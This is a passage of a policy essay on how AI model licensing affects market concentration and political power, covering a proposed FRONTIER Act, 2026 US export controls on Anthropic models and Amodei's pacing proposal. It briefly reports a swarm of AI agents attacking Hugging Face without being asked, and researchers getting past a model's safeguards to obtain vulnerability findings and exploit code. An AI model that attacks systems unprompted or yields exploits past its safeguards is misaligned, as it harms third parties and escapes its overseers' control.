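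Developers also face no routine delay before releasing a model, because they can publish the required report the same day. After a critical assessment, a very large developer must explain what it will do about the recommendations, but the assessment alone doesn't block a release.

The main risk of refusal comes from emergency orders. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend any frontier developer's model, including one from the smallest tier, after finding that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90 days, so a model could be off the market for 135 days before the Secretary had to make a new finding. At $50 million a month, that would cost the start-up in the earlier example about $225 million. An established company could usually keep selling its other models.

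The bill provides some protection. The developer could request a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and would get a decision within 30 days of the request. But courts couldn't review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional grounds. Amuse on X argues that by then a small developer's investors and engineers may have left. That is a fair concern about any company that depends on one model. The effect on entry depends on how often investors expect such orders, and would be small if Secretaries kept them for real emergencies.

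### A shortage of assessors

A shortage of assessors could unofficially cap the number of developers at the top of the market. The Commerce Department would license only assessors it found to be independent of the AI industry and to have an adequate plan for judging whether developers were controlling catastrophic risks. Few organisations may qualify. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the American AI Security Act, says outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk. He is arguing for his own bill, though, and the government would have to recruit from the same small group of experts.

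Suppose there are six very large developers, each needing 20 full-time specialists, and the licensed assessors employ 80 between them. That is enough for four developers, so the other two can't comply. The bill allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, or $365 million for one violation lasting a year.

The duty to retain an assessor would begin a year after Commerce first licensed one that could take on a client. An assessor with room for only one client could therefore start that year for every existing very large developer. A company that later grew into the top tier would have only 90 days to find an assessor, perhaps after its established rivals had hired most of those available. To avoid this, a company might limit its spending to stay below the threshold.

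A shortage of licensed assessors would mostly affect companies with billions of dollars in revenue, so it wouldn't stop a start-up from entering the market. It could still raise a smaller company's costs, because auditors for the large tier don't need a licence but do need experts in frontier AI safety, whom the licensed assessors would also be trying to hire.

Auditing markets can become very concentrated. In 2008 the US Government Accountability Office found that four accounting firms audited about 98% of the 1,500 largest public companies. AI assessors would have far fewer potential clients, leaving even less room for competing firms.

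The sponsors anticipated part of the problem. Assessors could subcontract specialised work. They would also be immune from most lawsuits over the models they assess, which should encourage more organisations to apply. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on assessors' capacity and on barriers to entry. Amuse on X calls that report "useful and late", and wants Congress to require published waiting times and to consider letting developers take valid evidence from one assessor to another. Those changes would help, but it would help more to suspend the deadline for any developer that can show that no licensed assessor has room, because a shortage of assessors would then not put that developer in breach of the law.

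### Where the bill stood in December 2026

Neither chamber had passed the FRONTIER Act by early December. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July, and the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Crowell & Moring counted 11 bipartisan co-sponsors by mid-November. Its lead Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December on a combined package (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). He still wanted to pass the summer's AI legislation before the new Congress opens on 3 January, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (*Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ*, 2026).

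Lori Trahan, the lead Democrat, has meanwhile been rewriting the bill. She published a summary of her version on 19 November, but Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that no bill text had followed. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Her version would require more incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Frontier developers would probably pay most of the cost of those audits.

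Trahan's other main change could matter more to small developers. The July bill would stop states from imposing their own frontier-safety disclosure, audit and incident-reporting rules. Her version would displace only weaker state laws and leave stricter ones in force. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, said at a December panel that inconsistent state requirements burden smaller businesses most. His members would benefit from a single national rule, but his reasoning is sound, because learning a second state's rules costs about the same for a firm of any size. Trahan's version would give up some of the savings from a single rule so that states could demand more.

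### When licensing raises concentration

The bills discussed here would affect competition very differently. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would barely change concentration among developers, because it puts the largest costs on companies that can easily afford them, has no routine approval step, and doesn't limit the number of developers. It could slightly help developers behind the leaders, since they would be exempt from duties that the leaders have to meet. This assumes that emergency orders are rare and that assessors are available when a growing company needs one.

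The American AI Security Act is riskier for newcomers because of its review before release, although the deadline limits how long the government can delay a model by failing to act. The pause in the superintelligence bill would do the most to protect existing sellers from new ones, especially if setting up the new department took years.

A licence is likely to raise market concentration if it reaches developers whose other costs are low, or if officials can refuse or delay applications without reasons or a deadline. A limit on the number of licences will raise it whenever more firms would otherwise have entered. Where none of these conditions holds, the cost of computing is a far bigger obstacle to entry than the licence, so even if the market remained highly concentrated, abolishing the licence would do little to change that.

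## What a licence does to political power

A licence can change who gets to use the best AI models, and who decides on that access, even if it leaves every AI company in business. It can change how many actors hold the most capable AI, how long one of them stays ahead, how much leverage officials gain over developers, and whether outsiders can see a dangerous use and stop it. Each of these changes can concentrate or spread political power, depending on what the licence covers and who issues it.

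### How many actors hold the most capable AI

If the government lets only two developers train frontier models, fewer rivals could expose or resist an attempt by either one to seize power. But a licence can keep dangerous models away from criminals and hostile governments. It can also widen access if the licensing authority makes developers offer a model to universities or rivals as a condition of approval.

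President Trump's June 2026 order includes a mild version of this. He told the Department of Homeland Security to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including frontier models where appropriate. Better defensive tools make a hospital harder to attack, but they don't enable it to restrain a government.

A national licence also does little to restrict developers abroad. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3, which came close to the leading American models on independent benchmarks and reportedly beat them on some, according to the Greek news site Reporter. A strict American licence could therefore reduce the number of American organisations with the best AI without changing the number of Chinese ones.

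### How long a capability lead lasts

The effect on a leader's advantage depends on whose work the licence delays. Suppose a developer finishes a model six months before its rivals can match it, and would normally release it after one month. The government then introduces a two-month review.

| Who waits for the two-month review | Lead over rivals | Time before outsiders can use the model |
|---|---|---|
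| Nobody | 6 months | 1 month |
| The leader, before release | 6 months | 3 months |
| The leader, before training | 4 months | 1 month |
| Rivals, before training | 8 months | 1 month |

A review before release triples the time during which only the developer, and perhaps the officials reviewing the model, can use it. The developer's lead stays at six months if rivals work independently, but it could grow to eight months if they catch up mainly by studying the released model.

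Making the leader wait before training cuts its lead by a third, so someone who fears a runaway leader has more reason to want a licence for training than one for release. But if the rule takes effect just after the leader has finished training, only its rivals have to wait, and the lead grows.

### Why a licence on release leaves internal use alone

A licence that covers only release doesn't restrict what a developer does with its unreleased models. Staff could still use one to plan a lobbying campaign or look for weaknesses in other organisations' computers. If officials refuse the licence, the developer keeps the model and the public can't use it, so the refusal gives the developer exclusive access.

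The refusal may still be the right decision for a model that is good at breaking into computers, but it protects people only from misuse by outsiders, not from misuse by a chief executive.

### Leverage over licence holders

An official who can delay or refuse a licence can ask for something in return for approving it. If a new model would bring in $500 million a month, a two-month delay would cost the developer $1 billion in sales, and the official might not have to give a reason. He could ask for a safety fix, but he could also ask the company to drop its limits on military use or make its chatbot's answers more favourable to the president. He may not need to ask, because a company that will need another approval in six months has good reason not to offend him.

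A licensing law could also leave officials with less leverage than they have now. Governments can already hurt an AI company without one, as the Department of War showed when it used procurement law against Anthropic. Officials would have less discretion if Congress made one statute the only means of restricting a model and gave developers a right to reasons and a prompt hearing, but adding a licence to the existing powers would give them more.

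Companies have leverage over officials too. Trump was due to sign a broader version of his order on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from technology leaders including David Sacks, his former AI adviser (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The draft would have asked developers to allow up to 90 days for government review. Industry representatives objected that this would slow their releases, and the final order asked for 30 days (EDUCAUSE, *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*).

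### Seeing and stopping dangerous uses

A licence can give outsiders information and a veto. The authority could make a developer report what its unreleased models can do, record who uses them, and get several people's approval for unusual uses. An executive would then find it harder to misuse a model in secret.

These conditions help much less if the information goes only to officials who keep it to themselves. Collecting the information also creates a new danger. The Congressional Research Service warned that attackers might target federal systems that hold sensitive details of many models.

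The licensor may also want to use the models. On 5 June, three days after his order on AI security, Trump issued a memorandum telling national security agencies to work with companies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the voluntary framework covers, and the agency has obvious uses for them. An intelligence agency may be very good at judging what a model can do, but it is a poor check on the government's own use of that model.

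### What the June order left in place

According to Tech Policy Press, some administration officials publicly compared their plan to an "FDA for AI" before the order, referring to the US agency that approves medicines. Trump rejected that idea in the final text, but less completely than it appears, because he wrote that nothing "in this section" authorised mandatory licensing, and that section deals only with the voluntary framework.

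A later clause in the order preserves all of federal agencies' existing legal powers, and another gives nobody a right to enforce the order in court. The Commerce Department could therefore still use its powers over exports, and a developer couldn't rely on the disclaimer to sue the department.

### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

Commerce used those powers ten days later. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's defensive cybersecurity programme.

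On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the extension of export controls to AI models and access to them unprecedented. Under American export rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen can count as an export even inside the United States. The letter therefore covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company didn't comply, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

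The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for every customer, including Americans, but kept its other models on sale. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected to the recall of a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

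According to Anthropic, the directive did not bar its American employees from using either model. For two weeks, the company could still use Mythos internally, but the partners who had been using it to defend their systems could not. The order restricted internal use more than a pure release licence would, because it excluded foreign staff. But it excluded them by citizenship, which has little to do with whether someone inside a company might abuse a powerful model.

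On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that he would permit "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). He didn't mention Fable, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* pointed out. He added that he could change the approved list at any time and bring back the licence requirement, according to the news site The State of AI.

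Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June and announced that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export either model (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic switched it off.

The government kept some influence after that. In its post about Fable's return, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with officials on giving Mythos to more Glasswing partners, American and foreign. It also promised the government early access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, staff to work alongside federal evaluators, and significant computing power for testing. Anthropic had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years, so it might have offered some of this anyway.

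### The staged release of GPT-5.6

Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, asked but did not order the company to limit the model to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

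OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June about 20 companies got a preview. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in a memo that the government was approving access customer by customer. The public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, said only that OpenAI had told the government which partners were taking part. It added that this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including people who defend computer systems.

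After more testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 would go on general release on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) cited a source who said the administration had given the company permission. A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decided when and how widely to release their models.

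### Gold Eagle and the partner lists

On 14 July, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse in which government and industry engineers find software vulnerabilities, check them and decide which to fix first. The White House wouldn't name the companies taking part, according to *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026).

Three days later, CNBC reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use the newest models, citing two people familiar with the matter (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)). Until then, Anthropic had chosen its own Glasswing partners, and OpenAI had chosen the members of Daybreak, its similar programme.

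Accounts of this report differ on how far the change had gone. Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that both partner lists now required government approval through Gold Eagle. According to Reporter's summary, the two programmes might need approval in future if the administration carried out its plan. *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, in the National Law Review, treats Gold Eagle as a separate, voluntary scheme that doesn't alter the framework for reviewing models. Officials certainly approved users of Mythos and GPT-5.6 in June, but it is much less clear whether they have approved every list since.

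### The unpublished framework

An official announced in early August that the framework was complete. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House wouldn't disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. Companies still wanted trusted-partner status, which by September was perhaps "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*. The headline suggests that applicants understood little about the process.

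In October, Conner listed questions that the secrecy had left open, including whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a ban could remove an outside check, since Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch.

Most recently, on 3 December, the six signatories of the separate White House accord on AI agreed to announce by the end of the month how they would monitor their models, including for unexpected access to computer systems, according to CNA. Each also aims to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by 31 January 2027. Unlike a review before release, these controls could apply to models a company uses only internally. But the companies will run the controls and hire the auditors themselves, and the published commitments give no outsider a veto.

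### Did the market change?

The events of June and July had no obvious effect on market concentration. No frontier developer shut down. Anthropic lost its best public model for less than three weeks and kept selling the others. OpenAI's customers waited 13 days. In August, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission still considered competition among developers fierce.

OpenAI's prices don't suggest that it exploited its rival's absence. When it announced GPT-5.6 prices on 26 June, Fable was still offline. OpenAI said that Terra, the mid-range version, performed about as well as GPT-5.5 at half the cost. Terra was priced at $2.50 per million input tokens, which implies about $5 for GPT-5.5, the same as the price of Sol, the new flagship. If OpenAI had expected the controls to give it market power, it might have charged more for Sol, though it may simply have expected Fable to return soon.

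The evidence on market shares is weaker. Menlo Ventures and Wang and colleagues conducted their surveys before June, so they can't show whether customers switched. Any lasting effect would probably appear first abroad. According to a news report reposted by Rep. Liccardo's office, the controls shook trust around the world that people could depend on the best American AI. A foreign bank with this concern might switch to an openly published model that nobody could turn off, but such a shift would take years to show up in sales.

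The early-access lists might affect competition among AI's customers more than competition among its developers. A bank with Mythos could find flaws in its software weeks before a bank without it. Thirteen days is a small advantage, but the same companies could get it repeatedly if officials keep choosing the partners for every major model.

### Who gained the power to decide access?

The power to decide who could use the newest models shifted quickly in June, and most of it moved back.

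| Period in 2026 | Model | Customers with access | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | Fable 5 | The public | Anthropic |
| 9–12 June | Mythos 5 | A few Glasswing partners | Anthropic |
| 12–26 June | Both | None | Commerce, whose order led Anthropic to switch them off |
| 26–30 June | Mythos 5 | Approved American organisations | Commerce |
| 26 June–8 July | GPT-5.6 | About 20 companies | OpenAI, with officials' approval |
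| From 1 July | Fable 5 | The public | Anthropic |

Cabinet and White House officials gained a say over access to Mythos and GPT-5.6. Anthropic and OpenAI lost some control, and so did their customers, who could no longer get a model just by agreeing terms with its developer.

One could see this as a check on the companies, though officials could veto only outsiders' access. Before June, a few executives alone decided who would get a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human expert. Afterwards, they needed officials to agree, but they kept their own access. An organisation that officials left off a list had no published criteria to meet and no known way to appeal.

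Few people could overrule the officials either. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had reviewed the controls on Anthropic and that the law didn't require such a review (S&P Global, 2026). Congress could at least demand an explanation, but the hearing came more than two weeks after the controls had ended.

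None of this amounts to concentrated political power as defined earlier. Officials couldn't use their control of partner lists to rule the country, and the controls on Fable and Mythos lasted 18 days. Officials did gain leverage, because developers now know that Commerce can take a model away overnight.

### The government's reasons and the critics' fears

The government said it was concerned that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries might use the models (Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)). Officials had learned of a report in which researchers at Amazon got around Fable's safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities. The model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

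Anthropic replied that other models could do the same. It tested several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could also reproduce the demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new filter that, by its own measurement, blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, though it also rejected more harmless requests.

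If those tests are right, they undermine the case for withdrawing Fable, because a foreign spy could have used one of the other models. They are less relevant to Mythos, which lacks some of Fable's safeguards and which Anthropic considers unusually attractive to attackers. Anthropic had an interest in the result, and officials may have had intelligence they couldn't share. But Anthropic says the government gave it only verbal evidence at the time, so outsiders can't properly weigh the two accounts.

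Officials also say that participation is voluntary. That was untrue for Anthropic between 12 and 30 June, when it needed an actual export licence. It was legally true for OpenAI, which called its own case voluntary, according to Fortune (2026). Whether the system amounts to de facto licensing depends on what happens to a developer that refuses, and OpenAI didn't refuse. But it received its request while Anthropic's models were still offline under a government order, which must have made refusal look risky. The case for calling the system de facto licensing is therefore strong for June and early July, but for the months since, it depends on a framework that the public can't read.

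The critics most fear that officials will use this power against companies they dislike. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who holds back one developer's model while approving one from a rival his family has invested in. It also thinks officials could secretly demand changes to what a model tells its users. The Center gives no real example of either, and it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

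The fear has some basis, because a federal judge found that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic in its dispute with the Department of War. But OpenAI faced restrictions too, and Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took the GPT-5.6 request as evidence that Anthropic wasn't being singled out. The request makes pure retaliation less likely, but it doesn't show equal treatment, since OpenAI got a polite request and Anthropic was threatened with prosecution. The difference could reflect hostility to Anthropic, or simply that Fable was already in public use and GPT-5.6 wasn't.

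Anthropic doesn't oppose government control in principle. When it protested against the June order, it said officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### How far the episode generalises

The United States improvised its controls, so its experience can't show how a licence created by Congress would work. Lutnick's letter came with no published criteria, no prior hearing and no deadline for a decision. A statute could require all three. The leverage that officials gained in June is therefore evidence about the effects of discretion and secrecy more than about those of licensing itself.

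Three models and two companies are too few to distinguish this administration's habits from those of governments in general. A president with no quarrel with Anthropic might have handled the Amazon report in a phone call, and one who wanted to control the industry might have kept the export controls for a year. The restrictions were also too brief to show whether licensing prolongs the leading company's advantage. Measuring that would take at least one full cycle of training and release.

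No court ruled on the controls before Commerce withdrew them. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) questioned whether export law lets the government dictate who can use an AI system. Anthropic complied within hours and the controls ended within three weeks, so the next developer to receive such a letter won't know whether it could win in court.

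## Testing arguments that pass from market concentration to political power

The June controls changed who decided on access to the newest models without changing the number of companies selling them. Yet many arguments about licensing go from evidence about sellers to a conclusion about who will hold political power. These arguments usually leave out a premise, and the best way to test them is to state the missing premise and ask whether it is true.

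### Why people mix up the two concerns

These arguments are confusing partly because "monopoly" and "concentration of power" can describe either a market or a state. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in September 2026, the Chinese newspaper Global Times saw an attempt to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The newspaper was using the language of competition policy to complain about one country's power over another.

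The same few companies also come up in both discussions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead in sales to businesses, and they train the models that people worry someone could misuse to seize power.

Market share is also easier to measure than political power. Anyone with sales estimates can calculate a concentration index, but there is no comparable measure of how hard it would be for a court to stop a developer's executives. This makes it tempting to use the index as a substitute for a measure of political power.

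Opponents of a rule can also strengthen their case by invoking the more serious concern about political power. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that regulation would burden new AI companies. It then concludes that established companies would get a virtual monopoly over something they themselves consider immensely dangerous, and compares Anthropic to someone who tells you to put down your weapon while pointing their own at you. Evidence about start-ups' costs can't support such a serious conclusion without further steps.

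### Antitrust's political tradition

Some people combine the two concerns deliberately. Louis Brandeis, who sat on the US Supreme Court from 1916 to 1939, thought very large companies threatened self-government as well as competition. Robert Pitofsky, a law professor who later chaired the FTC, defended a more moderate version in *The Political Content of Antitrust* (1979). He called it "bad history, bad policy, and bad law" to leave political values out of antitrust.

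Pitofsky had three political worries about concentrated industries: that great economic power might produce antidemocratic political pressure, that the private decisions of a few people might control everyone else's welfare, and that the state would have to intervene much more in an economy dominated by a few giants. The third worry applies well to AI, because officials can supervise or pressure three companies more easily than three hundred.

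A narrower view of antitrust was gaining support at the time. In *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978), Robert Bork argued that antitrust should serve only consumer welfare, which mostly means looking at prices, output and quality. The following year, in *Reiter v. Sonotone*, the Supreme Court quoted his description of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, as a "consumer welfare prescription".

The older tradition has revived, and Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman apply it to AI in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that concentration could give a few companies outsized influence over what people read and hear, in addition to the political influence that wealth brings. Because antitrust cases take years and deal with one company at a time, they prefer publicly owned alternatives and rules set in advance, such as duties to serve all customers on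 equal terms.

Someone in this tradition who says that licensing "concentrates power" may well mean both market power and political power. But whether the first leads to the second in a given case is a factual question, and economists have studied part of it.

### Does market power buy political influence?

In *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017), the economist Luigi Zingales describes a "Medici vicious circle", in which a company uses its money to gain political influence, then uses that influence to make more money, for example by getting rules that keep out competitors. Zingales thinks this is hard for companies in a fragmented, competitive economy and easier once they have market power. He also says the circle depends on factors outside the market, including the courts, the press and campaign finance rules.

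Steven Callander, Dana Foarta and Takuo Sugaya's *Market Competition and Political Influence* (2022) presents a mathematical model in which companies compete for customers while a policymaker decides how much to protect them from rivals. Market power brings political influence, which brings more market power, but only up to a point. Once a company becomes too dominant, its interests and the policymaker's start to diverge. One explanation is that a company with no serious rivals has little reason to pay for protection, so a politician who benefits from selling protection would rather keep a rival in business. This doesn't necessarily help customers, because in the model the policymaker's self-interest can make the market less efficient.

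In *Political Power and Market Power*, Bo Cowgill, Andrea Prat and Tommaso Valletti combined records of US mergers from 1999 to 2017 with records of lobbying and campaign contributions. If size and market power encourage lobbying, a merged company should spend more on lobbying than the two companies did separately. They found that lobbying by both the companies and their industries' trade associations tended to rise with mergers. Mergers were also associated with new in-house lobbying teams and new corporate political action committees. The evidence on campaign contributions was weaker.

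The result is an association and may not be causal, since a company that expects a fight over new rules might both buy a rival and hire lobbyists. Lobbying spending measures effort, so the data can't show how often the companies got the policies they wanted. Still, the theory and the data both support the modest claim that market power tends to increase companies' efforts to influence politics.

### What AI companies spend on politics

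AI companies spend heavily on elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It opposes leaving AI rules to individual states, and said it had raised $125 million in 2025 for the 2026 midterms. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

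Direct lobbying is much cheaper. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending roughly $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025. All industries together spent $5.3 billion, according to Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026).

This spending doesn't fit Zingales's circle neatly. Anthropic lost money in 2025, so monopoly profits can't have paid for its $20 million donation in February 2026. Investors can fund political spending in the hope of future profits, even while a company faces strong competition. More competition among developers therefore might not reduce political spending.

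The two groups also want different things. A single unopposed pro-industry group could have more influence than two that are fighting each other, even if it spent less than the two combined. An agreement on policy among the main developers could affect political influence more than a change in any company's market share.

### Influence over rules is not coercion

*The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, by Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), gives an example of technology companies successfully influencing legislation. Around 2019, when campaigners wanted to ban police from using facial recognition, several companies stopped resisting regulation and backed weaker rules. Washington state then passed a law, supported by Microsoft, that provided for optional audits and consultation instead of a ban.

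If Microsoft's support decided the outcome, the company had real political influence, and people whom the police wrongly identified may have been harmed as a result. But Microsoft couldn't arrest anyone, and the legislature could still pass a stricter law the next year. Zingales makes a similar distinction when he says that the largest corporations had almost everything governments have except the power to wage war and the legal power to detain people. He adds that many would say companies can sometimes use even those powers through a friendly government.

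A company's influence gets closer to concentrated political power when the company uses it to remove checks on itself. A company that lobbies for a tax break wants public money, which a later legislature can take back. If it lobbies to keep inspectors away from its unreleased models, it makes misuse harder to discover, and a later legislature may not know that anything is wrong. The subject of the lobbying is therefore more informative than the amount spent. Brennan and colleagues feared a federal law that would cancel stricter state rules in return for modest disclosure duties. By this test, lobbying for such a law would deserve more attention than a larger campaign for subsidies.

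### "Licensing protects incumbents, so it concentrates political power"

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, makes the first half of this argument about Amodei. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that Sacks accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic uses fear to get strict rules that only it can easily follow. In an exchange on X with the investor Gavin Baker, Amodei objected to the "Silicon Valley shorthand" of treating regulation, capture and concentrated power as the same thing.

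The argument also requires that the protected companies can turn their extra profits into power that courts and legislatures can't check, and that the licence strengthens the companies at least as much as it restrains them. Amodei's proposal to slow down AI development is a good test because critics say it would create a cartel.

#### What Amodei proposed

In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was speeding up the development of its own successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He proposed three steps:

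1. Every frontier developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of continuing access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once and asked governments to require it of the others.
2. Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

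The second step raises the antitrust problem. The law firm Holland & Knight explains that developers might agree to limit the computing power they use for training, the kinds of training they do, or their use of AI to improve AI. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Amodei wrote that the government would have to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

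Amodei supported regulation as well as a private agreement. The American Conservative quotes him as saying that regulating all US frontier companies would be the most effective method, because it would cover those unwilling to cooperate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for such a law, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself. According to Hot Air's summary of the principles, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), the government could block the training and internal use of a dangerous model as well as its release.

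#### The critics' case

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to letting a few commercially aligned companies write the rules under an antitrust waiver. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse" in its headline summary.

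Il Foglio explains how a company could profit from a rule that costs it money. Anthropic is at a disadvantage if it alone pays for evaluators, but if the state makes everyone pay, it gains an advantage over any competitor that finds the cost harder to bear, which economists call raising rivals' costs.

The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year. That is about 0.6% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the first half of 2026. A newcomer earning $600 million a year would spend a third of its revenue on the same bill. A smaller company would presumably need fewer evaluators, and the law could exempt it, so the strength of this objection depends on which companies the rule covers.

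Leading companies might also welcome the chance to spend less, since each now spends billions partly because it fears that the others will overtake it. The American Conservative compares a pacing agreement to the National Recovery Administration, a Depression-era scheme in which the US government let industries write codes limiting competition. The Supreme Court struck it down in 1935. The magazine also cites the railways, which wanted published rates so that no company could secretly undercut the others.

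The railway comparison identifies a real difficulty. An agreement to slow down won't last unless each company can check that the others are keeping to it, but the same checks would help a cartel catch members who cheat. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that a data centre training a successor model looks the same from the outside as one answering questions about recipes. Someone therefore has to look inside, whether the agreement is for safety or profit.

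#### The law on agreements among competitors

US courts judge most agreements among competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits for competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, including price-fixing and bare agreements to limit output, as illegal without considering any justification.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could put an agreed pause in the second group. Even under the rule of reason, a safety defence might fail. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favour of it.

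*Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, sets out four versions of a scheme in which developers stop work on models that fail safety tests. Felstead's analysis suggests that the antitrust risk depends on which version developers adopt.

| How the pause works | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides alone | Low | There is no agreement |
| Developers agree to pause together | High | A court could see a limit on output |
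| Each developer hires the same auditor, who triggers pauses | In between | One company's failed test still holds back the others |
| A law requires the pause | Low | Obeying a law isn't a conspiracy |

Several officials say no antitrust exemption is needed. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety and security, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. In 2014, the two federal antitrust agencies said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, also thought companies didn't need a waiver to discuss safety.

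The two sides are partly discussing different kinds of cooperation. The 2014 statement covers warnings about attacks and ways to defend against them. According to Mondaq, it doesn't necessarily settle whether competitors may agree on the pace of development or the timing of releases. Developers can therefore probably warn one another about a dangerous flaw without a waiver, but agreeing to slow down would carry a serious legal risk. European law makes a similar distinction, according to a summary of an analysis by the competition lawyer Huijts. Companies may be able to discuss common safety standards if they don't hinder new or growing competitors.

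A waiver from federal agencies would also have limits. Felstead notes that state attorneys general don't have to follow federal enforcement policy, and that private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses. He thinks the cleanest solution is a statute that requires the pause. A waiver that officials could withdraw would also give them leverage over the companies relying on it.

#### Harm to buyers and limits on power

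Pacing could reduce the leading companies' power even if the critics are right that it would harm customers. Suppose the leaders are six months ahead of the followers, and every company normally makes one month's progress each month. The table shows what happens after a year in which some or all of them work at half speed.

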